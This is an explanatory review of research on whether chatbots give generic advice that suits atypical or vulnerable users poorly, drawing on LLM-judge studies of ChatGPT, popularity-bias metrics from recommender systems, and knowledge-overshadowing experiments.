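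Exercise advice is safe for most people. The danger usually comes from a fact about the user's body that the question gives them no reason to mention. *The Severance Problem* (Litvak and Liu, 2026) gives a similar example of someone who wants to train for a marathon and has an undisclosed heart condition. Questions about symptoms, by contrast, reveal that something may be wrong. The judge rates many answers to them as risky even without the user's history, and including that history raises the rated risk by less.

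The component ratings fit this explanation. Adding the user's history raised the rated likelihood of harm by 0.55 to 0.73 points on the seven-point scale, but the rated severity by only 0.32 to 0.39. A judge can often tell from the advice alone how bad an injury would be, but needs to know about the user to tell how likely it is.

Fitness conversations also had more room to get worse, since so few were high-risk at first, but that doesn't explain the whole increase. When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared conversations with the same initial score and adjusted for country, age and gender, the odds of becoming high-risk were still 3.2 times as high for fitness advice as for general health information.

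Emotional support had the next-largest increase. ChatGPT encouraged a Brazilian user to lower their boundaries and grow closer to a relative who had abused them in childhood. The same advice is harmless in most families.

### Newer versions of ChatGPT

The share of advice rated high-risk rose with each main version from GPT-3.5 through GPT-4o and GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, in all four countries. The ratings were context-blind, so they measure how safe the advice is for a generic user.

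| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1, but the sample contains only 30 to 282 GPT-5.2 conversations per country. GPT-5-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, had the highest rate of any version in every country, at 30.1–40.6%.

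Although people may have asked newer models harder questions, the trend remained after the researchers adjusted for topic and country. Among 240 people who took health questions to both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, 19.0% of GPT-5 conversations were high-risk, compared with 27.8% of GPT-5.1 conversations.

Longer conversations could be part of the explanation. Each conversation gets the score of its worst answer, so more answers mean more chances of a low score. If every answer had a 5% chance of being high-risk, the chance of at least one high-risk answer would be 19% in a conversation with four answers and 34% in one with eight, even though the individual answers would be no worse. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models may sustain longer conversations and may refuse less often. They claim only that risk did not decline as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT.

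### Can the judge be trusted?

Both studies depend on a language model as the judge, and it might give a lower score just because it has read a long list of someone's troubles. The context-aware prompt in both studies made this more likely by allowing the judge to subtract a point for a user with multiple constraints and add one for a user with strong resources.

The scores for users with low vulnerability show that the judge didn't mark every answer down just because it saw a profile. They are weak evidence of anything more, because they rose by at most about 0.7 points and the instructions allowed the judge to add a full point. For highly vulnerable users, the deduction the instructions allowed could account for up to half of the two-point fall.

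Users with medium vulnerability provide a fairer test, because the prompt didn't mention any adjustment for them. Their scores fell by 0.5 to 1.0 points for health advice but by less than 0.3 for financial advice, so some of the effect on health advice seems to be independent of the adjustment. The Kempermann scoring guide still favoured tailored answers, though, because it listed generic advice that ignores the user's constraints as an example of moderate risk.

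Roy Chowdhury and Garimella checked for the same problem using the ratings of likelihood, severity and safeguards, which had the same scoring guide with and without the user's history. All three moved towards greater risk, so the permitted deduction can't be the whole explanation. But a judge that rated any advice as riskier after reading about an illness would probably change all three as well. A better check would give the judge the history of a different, equally vulnerable user. If the scores fell just as far, the judge would be reacting to vulnerability in general and not to a conflict between the advice and the user's condition.

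Research on other kinds of context suggests that language models acting as judges more often change their verdicts too little than too much. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models that judged whether requests were safe. Irrelevant background information hardly affected their accuracy. When the definition of "unsafe" changed, the models changed about 5% of their verdicts on one set of requests, although the new definitions required changes to more than 15%. But the background information in this study explained slang and local references, and a description of a sick or poor person might have more influence.

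Social details can sway models. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that, in the emergency cases Omar and colleagues tested, models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients and more often advised no further tests for low-income ones. The Kempermann profiles include income, ethnicity and religion, so the judge could have reacted to those as well as to medical facts.

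Human checks would settle much of this, but few have been done. Kempermann and colleagues did not compare the judge's scores with experts' scores, and they call this a fundamental limitation. In the ChatGPT study, one of the two researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in every one. That gives the context-blind ratings some support, although someone looking for a fault may be inclined to find one. Nobody checked the context-aware ratings in this way.

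The closest comparison with clinicians comes from a different experiment, *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (Sayres, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which Gemini 3.0 Flash answered 2,257 health questions with and without the patient's medical record. Clinicians rated the answers to 95 of the questions, and a model rated the answers to all of them. As in a context-aware rating, both saw the full record even when the answer had been written without it.

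Clinicians gave the generic answers an average helpfulness rating of 0.13 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.53 for answers based on a short summary of the record. The model's ratings of the same subset were 0.18 and 0.85. Both rated the generic answers as less helpful to these patients, but the difference was much larger in the model's ratings.

Their results agreed less on safety, where the model's assessment showed some benefits from using the record but the clinicians found no significant difference. The clinicians noted that some generic answers missed warning signs, such as a history of sleep apnoea, but described others as unlikely to cause harm. Their sample of 95 could easily miss a small difference, and the model compared far more answers. Still, the clinicians' result is a reason to doubt that generic advice is as dangerous as the Kempermann scores for highly vulnerable users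 suggest. The evidence that such advice often suits these people poorly is much stronger.

### How an average hides the problem

If the judge's scores are even roughly right, a good average can hide poor advice for a minority. Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of users have low vulnerability, 20% medium and 10% high. With GPT-5's health scores, the average context-aware rating would be 0.7 × 5.4 + 0.2 × 4.5 + 0.1 × 3.0, or about 5.0, which is close to the context-blind score of 5.1. A developer who looked only at the average would see no problem, even though one user in ten was getting advice rated "somewhat unsafe". Average scores for recommender systems can hide poor service to people with niche tastes in the same way.

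None of this shows that repetition in the training text is the cause, because a model that had learned the specialist guidance would also give generic answers if it had no information about the user. Neither study examined training data or compared models trained on different mixtures of advice. To find out whether repetition matters, researchers would have to change how often a piece of advice appears in the training text and see whether the model's answers change.

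## How do recommender systems measure a tilt towards the popular?

Testing whether repetition tilts a language model towards common advice requires a way to measure the tilt. Recommender-system researchers have measured a similar tilt for years in recommendations of films, books and music.

A recommender system picks a few items for each user from a large catalogue. Many systems rely on collaborative filtering, which uses other people's behaviour and needs no information about the items. For example, UserKNN finds the people whose past ratings most resemble the user's and recommends what they liked, while ItemKNN recommends items similar to those in the user's history. Popular items appear in many more histories, so both methods are more likely to recommend them. People then watch or buy what the system recommends, and the next version is trained on data that favour popular items even more.

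### What people see and how well it suits them

*Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (Lichtenberg, Buchholz and Schwöbel, 2024) counts recommendations as showing popularity bias only when they are more popular than the user's own history would warrant. By this definition, a system that mostly recommends blockbusters to someone who mostly watches them is not biased.

*Leave No User Behind* (Li, Urbano and Hanjalic, 2021) defines mainstream bias as a tendency to give better recommendations to users with mainstream tastes. Users can be outside the mainstream because they like obscure items or because they dislike what most people like. For example, a man might watch only famous films but hate most of the ones that everybody else loves. A system could show him films of exactly the usual popularity and still serve him badly, so measuring only the popularity of the recommended items would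 miss the problem.

The safety ratings for users with low and high vulnerability are closer to a measure of mainstream bias, because they compare how well the answers suit different people rather than measure how common the advice is.

### Three formulas and a worked example

Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences*, sort the usual measures into three families. Some give the average popularity of everything the system recommends. Others measure how heavily the recommendations concentrate on a few items. The rest compare the popularity of a user's recommendations with the popularity of that user's history, which makes them the most useful for atypical users. Average popularity lift belongs to this last family:

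lift = (average popularity of recommendations − average popularity of history) / average popularity of history

Popularity here is a count, such as the number of people who have rated a film. A lift of 0 means no tilt, and a lift of 1 means that the recommendations are on average twice as popular as the history. Log popularity difference, which Lichtenberg and his co-authors introduced, takes the logarithm of each count before averaging:

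log difference = average of log(popularity) over recommendations − average of log(popularity) over history

The Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income, measures how unequal a set of counts is. For n items sorted from least to most popular, with counts x₁ to xₙ:

Gini = sum over i of (2i − n − 1) × xᵢ / (n × sum of all the counts)

The Gini index is 0 when all the items are equally popular. Lichtenberg and colleagues apply it to the popularity of the items in a list and subtract the user's index from the recommender's. Schirmer and colleagues apply it to how often the system recommends each item in the catalogue, so Gini indices from different papers may not be comparable.

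Suppose a user has watched two films, one with 100 ratings and one with 1,000, and the system recommends two films with 1,000 and 10,000 ratings. The average count rises from 550 to 5,500, so the lift is (5,500 − 550) / 550, or 9. The base-10 logs of the rating counts are 2 and 3 for the watched films, and 3 and 4 for the recommended films. Their averages are 2.5 and 3.5, so the log difference is 1, which corresponds to a tenfold increase in popularity.

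| Case | Lift | Log difference (base 10) | Gini difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched 100 and 1,000; recommended 1,000 and 10,000 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Same, but the bigger recommended film has 100,000 | 90.8 | 1.5 | 0.08 |
| Watched 1,000 and 10,000; recommended 100 and 1,000 | −0.9 | −1 | 0 |

In the original example, the recommended films are ten times as popular, but the Gini difference is 0 because popularity is equally uneven in both pairs. It measures how much popularity varies, not its overall level.

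Lift has different weaknesses. Swapping the watched and recommended films changes it from 9 to −0.9, so a push towards the popular looks much larger than an equal push the other way. A single blockbuster can also multiply it by ten. This matters because counts of ratings have a heavy tail, with a few items accounting for a large share of the total. If the counts follow a power law with a heavy enough tail, the theoretical average is infinite, and a sample's average never settles however many items researchers add. Lichtenberg and colleagues estimated that film ratings have a tail this heavy. When they added films to the average one at a time, it jumped at the most popular film, which was around the 7,500th. Real counts can't be infinite, since no film can have more ratings than there are users, but a jump like that makes small differences in lift hard to trust. Taking logs largely solves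 the problem.

The choice of measure may matter less for ranking systems than this suggests, because lift and log difference were strongly correlated across the recommenders in the same paper.

Schirmer and colleagues point out that both measures compare only averages. A user who likes blockbusters and very obscure films equally could be recommended only moderately popular films, and the score would still be zero. Their own measure compares the full distribution of popularity. If 80% of the films in a person's history have fewer than 500 ratings, then about 80% of the films recommended to them should too. They also object that log difference depends on the size of the dataset, but that is true only if growth changes the relative popularity of items. Doubling every count adds the same amount to both averages, so the difference stays the same.

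### Users with little interest in popular films

Abdollahpouri, Burke and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, asked which users the tilt harms. They used about a million ratings from 6,040 users of the film site MovieLens and called a film popular if it was in the top 20% by number of ratings. They then divided the users by the share of popular films among those they had rated. That share was less than half for the lowest fifth, the niche users, and averaged more than 85% for the highest fifth.

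Four standard algorithms, tuned to similar precision, each generated ten recommendations for every user. All four raised the share of popular films for every group, and the increase was largest for niche users with every algorithm. Niche users had also rated the most films, so the algorithms had more information about their tastes than about anyone else's.

Part of this result comes from the formula, because lift divides by the popularity of the films in a user's history, which is low for niche users by definition. Suppose everyone receives the same list of films, and an average of 30% of users have rated each one. The lift is 2 for a niche user whose past films average 10%, and 0.2 for a blockbuster fan whose past films average 25%. A large lift for niche users therefore shows that the system has not adapted to them, but it doesn't measure how poorly the recommendations suit them.

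Accuracy is better evidence of that. Kowald (2025), in *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, divided users of music, film and anime sites into three equal groups by their interest in popular items. The group with the least interest got the least accurate predictions on all three sites, with both algorithms he tested. The differences were modest. On MovieLens, UserKNN's predictions missed this group's ratings by an average of 0.80 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.72 for the group with the most interest. The corresponding lifts were 0.64 and 0.20, so the gap looked much wider when measured by lift than by accuracy.

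In music, UserKNN's lift was 0.52 for the group with the least interest in popular artists and about 0.8 for the others, yet the first group still received the worst predictions. Kowald attributes this mismatch between lift and accuracy to repeat listening, because lift counts an artist once whether someone has played them once or 500 times.

### Children are not always niche users

Children contribute a small share of the data on most sites, so recommenders might serve them badly. Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Impacts of Mainstream-Driven Algorithms on Recommendations for Children Across Domains* by repeating and extending an earlier study. They used MovieLens for films, Book-Crossing for books and listening histories from Last.fm for music. Children, defined as users under 18 for films and books and under 17 for music, accounted for 2.8% of the recorded interactions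 for films, 2.9% for books and 10.8% for music.

The researchers scored each list of recommendations from 0 to 1, with more credit for placing items the user had chosen near the top. The results differed by domain. For films, one of the two personalised algorithms scored 0.292 for children and 0.322 for mainstream adults. For music, it scored 0.038 for children and 0.030 for the mainstream group, so children, the minority, got better recommendations. For books, the accuracy scores did not differ significantly between the two groups, but the recommended genres matched children's histories less well.

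The likely explanation is that children's tastes in music are more mainstream than adults'. The songs they listened to were more popular overall than those of the main age group, while their films and books were less popular. A system that favours hits therefore happens to suit them in music. The tilt mostly harms people who want something unusual, and a group can be a small share of the data without having unusual tastes. The same presumably applies to advice, since only some questions need a different answer for a 15-year-old than for an adult.

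Ungruh and her co-workers also trained the algorithms on children's data alone. The score for children fell from 0.292 to 0.197 for films and from 0.106 to 0.034 for books. The films dataset had only 218 children among its 5,949 users, so removing the adults removed nearly all the data. The lower scores therefore don't mean that adults' data are a better guide to children's tastes than children's own.

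The simplest method did not have this problem. Its score rose from 0.129 to 0.152 when it showed children the films most popular among children instead of those most popular among everybody. It needs so little data that 218 users may have been enough.

### When a long tail does not lead to bias

Researchers often blame popularity bias on the long tail, in which a few items have most of the ratings. Daniil, Slokom and colleagues (2024), in *On the challenges of studying bias in Recommender Systems*, tested whether the long tail is enough to cause it. They took a long-tailed dataset of book ratings, kept the record of who had rated which book, and replaced the ratings with artificial ones in five patterns. In one pattern the ratings were random, in another everybody tended to like popular books more, and in a third everybody tended to like them less. In the other two, only the users with the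 most ratings had such a preference. They then ran the recommender algorithm UserKNN with five different settings on each dataset.

When everybody preferred popular books, the lift ranged from 305% to 632% across the settings. With random ratings, it ranged from −36% to 65%, although the same people had rated the same books. It depended mainly on whether the program required at least two similar users, rather than one, to have rated a book before recommending it. Requiring two raised the lift because two similar users have rarely rated the same obscure book.

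The strangest result came from the pattern in which everybody disliked popular books. The lift was −36% with one setting, as one would hope, but more than 150% with others. Those other settings let the program include people with opposite tastes and count their opinions in reverse. These people also disliked popular books, so the program counted their dislike in the books' favour.

The datasets were deliberately extreme, and language models don't work like UserKNN. Still, the study is a good reason not to infer a tilt from counts alone. The effect of the long tail depended on what people thought of the popular items and on software details that many papers don't report. The same could well apply to advice. A fad diet may appear on thousands of pages, but if half of them warn against it, a raw count would exaggerate the support for it in the training text.

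### Language models as film recommenders

Language models learn from web text that discusses famous films far more than obscure ones, so Lichtenberg and colleagues thought the models might have a strong popularity bias. They gave four models a list of the films a MovieLens user had watched and asked for ten the user had not seen, none released after 2008. They did this for five samples of 1,000 users each. None of the models had been specially trained for the task.

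Hit rate in the table measures how often the recommendations included films the user had rated but the researchers had held back. The paper does not state the base of its logarithms, but the score for random picks makes sense only with natural logs. On that scale, the earlier worked example scores 2.3 instead of 1. The last column converts each score into a ratio, so 2 means a typical recommendation has twice as many ratings as a typical film in the user's history.

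| Recommender | Hit rate | Log popularity difference | Popularity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| UserKNN | 41.1% | 0.63 | 1.9 |
| ItemKNN | 28.2% | 0.96 | 2.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.1% | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7% | 0.68 | 2.0 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 5.7% | 0.57 | 1.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 5.4% | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| Most popular films for everyone | 1.4% | 1.46 | 4.3 |
| Random films | 0.1% | −4.02 | 0.02 |

All four models leaned towards popular films, but three leaned less than either standard method, and GPT-3.5 leaned only slightly more than UserKNN. Training on text full of famous films had not made the models unusually biased by this measure.

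The low hit rates make this less reassuring, because a recommender can get a good popularity score without matching anyone's taste. If about 73% of a list came from the most popular films and the rest were random, the two errors would cancel and the log difference would be close to zero, but the list would be almost useless. Averaging over users can also hide errors, because films that are too popular for niche users can offset films that are too obscure for blockbuster fans.

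The accuracy comparison was not quite fair to the language models, though. UserKNN and ItemKNN had all the other users' ratings, while each model had only one person's history. The models also weren't given the film catalogue, and up to 1.4 of every ten recommendations were unusable, for example because the film wasn't in it.

Lichtenberg and his co-authors then tried two instructions to correct the tilt. In one, they told the model to match the average popularity of the films the user had watched, and explained that this meant blockbusters for some people and niche films for others. In the other, they asked for "indie, niche, or less well-known movies".

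| Model | No instruction | Match the user's history | Niche films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 0.57 | 0.53 | −0.30 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.38 | 0.18 | −0.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.68 | 0.44 | −0.78 |
| GPT-4 | 0.39 | 0.34 | −0.97 |

Asking for a match helped a little, cutting Claude 2.1's score by half and GPT-3.5's by about a third, but it hardly changed the scores of GPT-4 and Claude Instant. The hit rate fell for every model except Claude Instant. When asked for niche films, all four models overshot. GPT-4's typical recommendation had little more than a third as many ratings as a typical film in the user's history, and its hit rate dropped from 8.1% to 0.5%. Part of that drop may be due to the scoring, which counted a good obscure film as a failure if it was outside the catalogue of 10,000.

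The models could evidently tell popular films from obscure ones, since their recommendations shifted a long way when they were asked to adjust for popularity. They were much worse at judging how large the shift should be for a particular person. A chatbot told to avoid mainstream advice might also overshoot, and this could do more harm than a poor film recommendation.

### Later studies

Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, also found a moderate tilt, but much better accuracy. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to recommend books, music and films, and compared the results with those of twelve other methods. GPT-4 was the most accurate for books, scoring nearly twice as high as the best conventional method. It came close to the best conventional method for music but was well behind for films.

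The table gives the average number of users who had interacted with each recommended item.

| Method | Books | Music | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular items for everyone | 138 | 348 | 182 |
| Most accurate collaborative filtering | 44 | 153 | 100 |
| GPT-4 | 40 | 102 | 96 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46 | 99 | 91 |
| Random items | 6 | 32 | 22 |

In all three domains, GPT-4 recommended less popular items than the most accurate collaborative method did, though some other methods favoured popular items much less than GPT-4 did. This measure has no baseline for each user, so it can't show whether the recommendations were more popular than people wanted. The paper's summary says GPT-4 favoured popular items less than GPT-3.5 did, but the figures support that only for books.

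For users with ten interactions or fewer, the average for GPT-4's films rose from 96 to 103, but the average for its music fell from 102 to 70. This comparison doesn't settle whether the model falls back on popular items when it has little information about the user, because these users may have different tastes.

Di Palma and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in the accuracy results, which is that the model may have recalled some of the answers instead of inferring them from the user's taste. Public rating datasets are on the web, and the researchers cite an estimate that GPT-4 had memorised about 81% of a larger MovieLens dataset.

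*The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (Hu, 2025) tests somewhat newer models, namely versions of Llama 3, Qwen2 and GPT-4o-mini. None of them did consistently well on all ten abilities in the benchmark. The best models were right 75% of the time when picking out items that people often buy or watch together, but only 13% of the time when choosing the item that best matched a particular user's profile. These results suggest that matching an individual is hard because the models are much better at using general facts about the population than at applying one person's history. Larger models did not do much better than smaller ones on most of the tasks.

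Recommenders with modern architectures do not always favour popular items. Schirmer and colleagues tested one based on a transformer, the kind of neural network that language models use, but trained on sequences of items rather than text. On two film datasets and one of beer ratings, it tended to recommend items less popular than those in users' histories. On a fourth dataset, of places people visited in Tokyo, its recommendations were about as popular as the places in users' histories.

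All these language models are well behind the current frontier, and *Bridging Semantic Understanding and Popularity Bias with LLMs* (2026) describes research on popularity bias in recommenders built on language models as underdeveloped. The results so far suggest that a severe tilt towards the popular is less inevitable than one might expect from the training data, at least for films, books and music.

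### An illustration for advice

None of these studies measured advice, but their formulas can be adapted to it. The example below shows how, using invented numbers.

| In a recommender system | In a chatbot that gives advice |
|---|---|
| An item, such as a film | A recommendation, such as "150 minutes of exercise a week" |
| Popularity: how many people have rated the film | How often the recommendation appears in an open training corpus |
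| Baseline: the films the user has watched | The guideline for the user's group |

Suppose an open corpus contains the adult exercise target 10,000 times and 1,000 instances of the adolescent target, an average of 60 minutes a day. A researcher posing as a 15-year-old asks a chatbot the same exercise question 100 times. It gives the adult target 60 times and the adolescent target 40 times. The average count of its answers is 0.6 × 10,000 + 0.4 × 1,000, or 6,400. The lift over the adolescent target's count is (6,400 − 1,000) / 1,000, or 5.4. The log difference, in base 10, is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 − 3, or 0.6.

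Now suppose the adult target appears 100,000 times and the chatbot's answers stay the same. The log difference doubles to 1.2, although the chatbot misadvises as many teenagers as before. The score combines how often the model gives the common advice with how common that advice is. Researchers would need to separately report the error rate, which matters more to users.

Mainstream bias is easier to apply to chatbots because it requires no counting. If the chatbot gives the right target to 98% of adults and 40% of adolescents, the gap is 58 percentage points. But the gap doesn't show whether the wrong answers were the widely repeated ones, because a chatbot that gave adolescents random targets could have the same gap.

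Counting is also harder for advice than for films. A film has one entry in a catalogue, but "150 minutes a week" and "half an hour, five days a week" are the same recommendation in different words. A useful count would have to group them and leave out pages whose writers mention the advice only to reject it. Even then, the count might not predict which advice a model produces.

The analogy with recommender systems fails at their baseline, which is a user's past choices. That standard is reasonable for taste, which has no correct answer, but guidance can be right or wrong whatever the user has chosen before. If a teenager had read mostly about crash diets, a system that matched her history perfectly would recommend more of them.

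Even for entertainment, recommendations that match a child's past choices may not suit the child's developmental maturity. Ungruh, Bellogín and colleagues (2026) examined both in *When Preference Is Not Enough* and concluded that the usual evaluations miss problems of this kind.

For advice, the baseline therefore has to come from the guideline, but even then a popularity score can mislead. If a chatbot replaced the recommended treatment for a rare condition with a useless one that appears equally often on the web, the log difference would be zero even though the advice was wrong.

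## Does repetition in the training text cause the tilt?

Language models recall a fact more reliably when it appears more often in their training text. That could explain why a model doesn't know the guidance for adolescents, but not why a model that knows it still gives them adult advice. For repetition to cause that, frequent advice would have to push out rarer guidance that the model has already learned. Researchers have tested this by controlling how often each statement appears in the training text, though they used invented facts and random words rather than advice.

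### More mentions, better recall

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) compared models' accuracy on factual questions with the number of training documents relevant to each question. Accuracy rose with the number of documents, and the researchers reported both correlational and causal evidence for the link. Larger models did better on rare facts, but they estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with little support in the training text.

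That estimate now looks too pessimistic, at least for Wikipedia facts, since the frontier models that Calderon and colleagues tested had stored nearly all of them. But those models still had more trouble recalling rare facts, and *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) also describes failures on rare knowledge that have persisted as models grew.

The same pattern appears in medicine. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *How does my language model understand clinical text?*, found that models did better with clinical jargon that is common in major training corpora. But terms that doctors use constantly in their notes are often rare in those corpora. They also found that a non-negligible share of documents in the corpora support disputed medical claims, which models can then repeat.

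A correlation like this can have other causes. For example, well-known facts may be easier to learn because people describe them in simpler or more uniform language.

### Diseases and patient groups

Cases where the training text differs from reality are more informative. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) examined such cases for diseases. It counted how often the names of 89 diseases appear within 50 to 250 tokens of words for six racial or ethnic groups and three gender categories in The Pile, an 825 GB open collection of English text. It then measured the probability that models assigned to sentences such as "[disease] patients are usually [group] in America", using ten wordings, and ranked the groups for each disease.

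To compare two rankings, they used Kendall's tau, which checks whether each pair of groups comes in the same order in both:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Six groups form 15 pairs. If 12 are in the same order in both rankings and 3 are not, tau is (12 − 3) / 15, or 0.6. Identical rankings score 1 and reversed rankings score −1.

Whatever their size or design, the models made associations that matched the differences in the training text and departed substantially from the real prevalence of the diseases in the United States. Some of the models were trained only on The Pile, so the researchers were counting the same text that those models had learned from. Because the associations followed the text where it differed from real prevalence, the text is their likelier source.

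The counts are rough. For example, "white blood cells" counted as a mention of white people, because software that could tell the two meanings apart was too slow for so much text. Only 15 of the 89 diseases had suitable official figures. The study also concerns how disease rates differ by race and gender, not what a doctor should recommend to a person of a given age.

*Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) examines something closer to advice by comparing how readily models trained on different corpora prescribe opioids to different groups. One corpus, HC4, consists of 89 billion tokens of healthcare text, and the others are general collections. Models trained on HC4 under-prescribed for elderly patients and over-prescribed for some ethnic groups, while models trained on general web text showed a different pattern. The choice of training text can therefore affect how a model's prescribing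 differs between groups, including age groups. But these corpora differ in far more than how often they mention each group, and the pattern also varied with model design.

### How one association can overshadow another

*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines how a frequent association can suppress a rarer one. In one example, a model asked to name a famous singer in North Korea answered "Kim Jong Un". The association between North Korea and its leader was so strong that the word "singer" had practically no effect on the answer.

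The experiments use two sets of training statements that share most of their words, and the few words that differ determine which answer is right. The table applies the same structure to exercise advice.

| Part of the statement | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | "I am … How much exercise do I need each week?" | The same |
| Distinguishing words | "35" | "15" |
| Answer | 150 minutes | 420 minutes |

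Suppose the training text contains m statements of the common version and n of the rare one. Every statement is true, so a model that used all the words in the prompt would get both versions right. Overshadowing occurs when the prompt contains "15" and the model still answers "150 minutes".

To measure this, Zhang and colleagues calculate a relative error rate:

R = p(common answer | rare prompt) / p(common answer | common prompt)

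If a model gave the adult figure to 45% of 15-year-olds and 90% of 35-year-olds, R would be 0.5. An R of 1 would mean age made no difference.

They found that R rises with three quantities. One is relative popularity, P = m/n. Another is relative length, L, which is the combined length of the shared and distinguishing words divided by the length of the distinguishing words. The third is the size of the model, S. In each case, R rises in proportion to the logarithm:

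R(P) = α log(P / P₀)

The researchers fit the constants α and P₀ to their results, and the formulas for L and S have the same form. Each tenfold increase in P adds the same amount to R. With an invented α of 0.2, a P₀ of 1 and base-10 logs, R would be 0.2 at a ratio of 10 to 1 and 0.4 at 100 to 1. The line can't keep rising forever, because with these values R would reach 1 at 100,000 to 1, where the model would already be ignoring age completely. The experiments covered ratios from 2 to 1 up to 100 to 1.

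Relative length matters because people usually state their age briefly. "I am 15. How much exercise do I need each week?" has 11 words, and only "15" distinguishes the teenager from an adult. If each word counts as one token, L is 11. If she adds 89 words about her training schedule that an adult could also have written, L rises to 100. If she instead writes "I am 15 and in year 10 at school", seven of the 17 words point to her age and L falls to about 2.4. The law would therefore predict more adult advice for a long message that mentions age once, and less for a message with several signs of age.

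The main experiments used statements made of randomly chosen tokens so the researchers could control every count. They then used the fitted law to predict how existing models would behave after fine-tuning on invented facts in ordinary English. In one task, the answer was "Dubai" for five event descriptions and "Istanbul" for a sixth, and the model tended to answer "Dubai" whatever the event. Across tasks, the predictions were off by an average of 8% of the actual rate, so a true rate of 50% might be predicted as 46% or 54%.

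Exercise advice differs from these statements in two ways. First, random tokens give no reason why a phrase goes with an answer, so a model can only memorise the link, whereas text about adolescents explains why they need more exercise. Second, adult advice on the web often mentions no age, so the training text may not link that advice to an age such as "35" that would compete with "15".

Zhang and colleagues also examined a real training corpus, Dolma, which is public and was used to train the open model OLMo. When they asked OLMo for outstanding male nurses, its list included a woman. By their count, Dolma mentions female nurses about 22 times as often as male ones. This fits the theory, but they report only five such failures, and in one of them the ratio was just 1.6 to 1. Without a similar count for questions the model answered correctly, it is hard to tell how well the ratio predicts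 errors.

### Do larger models overshadow more?

If the finding about model size applied to chatbots, more advanced models would give adult advice to more teenagers, which would be worrying. Zhang and colleagues tested models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They suggest that larger models lose small distinctions because they compress their training text more efficiently.

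The experiment is too unlike ordinary pretraining to support that conclusion about chatbots. Its synthetic training set had either 1.96 million or 19.6 million tokens (the paper gives both figures), while Dolma has three trillion. At the smaller figure, the 13-billion-parameter model had more than 6,000 parameters for every token in the set, whereas commercial models are trained on far more tokens than they have parameters. The models in the experiment were also trained on the same text about 40 times.

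The measure could also make small models look better than they are. R counts a mistake only if the model gives the common answer. A weak model that gives a random answer to the rare prompt may have a lower R without being more accurate.

Evidence from ordinary pretraining mostly favours larger models. They did better on rare facts in the work by Kandpal and colleagues, and the larger Gemma3 models that Calderon and colleagues tested were missing far fewer facts. Storing more facts doesn't prevent overshadowing, since only guidance a model has learned can be overshadowed. But given these results, a rise in R with size in models trained on a few million random tokens is weak evidence on whether GPT-6 gives teenagers worse advice than GPT-5 did.

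### Recovering the rarer answer

If a model has learned the rarer answer and the common one is suppressing it, it should be possible to recover the rarer answer without further training. Zhang and colleagues developed a way of doing this called CoDA. The program hides one token of the question at a time and compares the model's probabilities with and without it. When it finds a token that the model seems to be neglecting, it scores each possible next token like this:

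score = log p(answer | full question) − log p(answer | question with the token hidden)

In the earlier invented example, "I am 15" lowered the probability of the adult exercise figure only from 94% to 90%. If the youth figure accounts for the rest, its probability rises from 6% to 10%. With natural logs, the adult figure scores log(0.90 / 0.94), or −0.04, and the youth figure scores log(0.10 / 0.06), or 0.51. So the program picks the youth figure, although the model still gives the adult figure nine times the probability of the youth figure.

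CoDA raised accuracy on the random-token statements from 20.8% to 46.8% for Llama 2 and from 21.6% to 49.5% for Mistral. On invented facts about when events happened, it raised Llama 2's accuracy from 41.4% to 65.0%. The method doesn't change the model or give it new information, so in the cases it corrected, the model's probabilities must already have contained some information about the right answer. Asking the model to reason step by step slightly lowered accuracy on the invented dates.

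Gains on the two public datasets in the study, MemoTrap and NQ-Swap, are weaker evidence of stored knowledge. In a MemoTrap question, for example, the user asks for a proverb that ends in "thoughts", and the model has to avoid the familiar ending of "Actions speak louder than words". The prompt supplies the right word, so a correct answer shows that the model followed the prompt, not that it remembered something rare.

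The method could also overcorrect, because it rewards whatever the cue makes more likely. If a useless third answer rose from 1% to 2% when the user mentioned being 15, it would score 0.69 and beat the youth figure. CoDA excludes only tokens less than a hundredth as likely as the top token. CoDA also worked less well when the imbalance was greater, which is when an atypical user would need it most.

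### Knowing both facts and still choosing wrongly

Stronger models can also fail to use relevant facts that they get right when asked about them separately. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* with ScientistQA, a set of 2,925 questions. Each question names two similar scientists and gives a description that fits both except for one fact, which rules one of them out. The researchers also asked the model separately about that fact for each scientist. The last column of the table gives the error rate when the prompt also contained both scientists' profiles.

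| Model | Reasoning | Errors | Share of errors where the model knew both facts | Errors with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Low | 23.9% | 60.7% | 0.2% |
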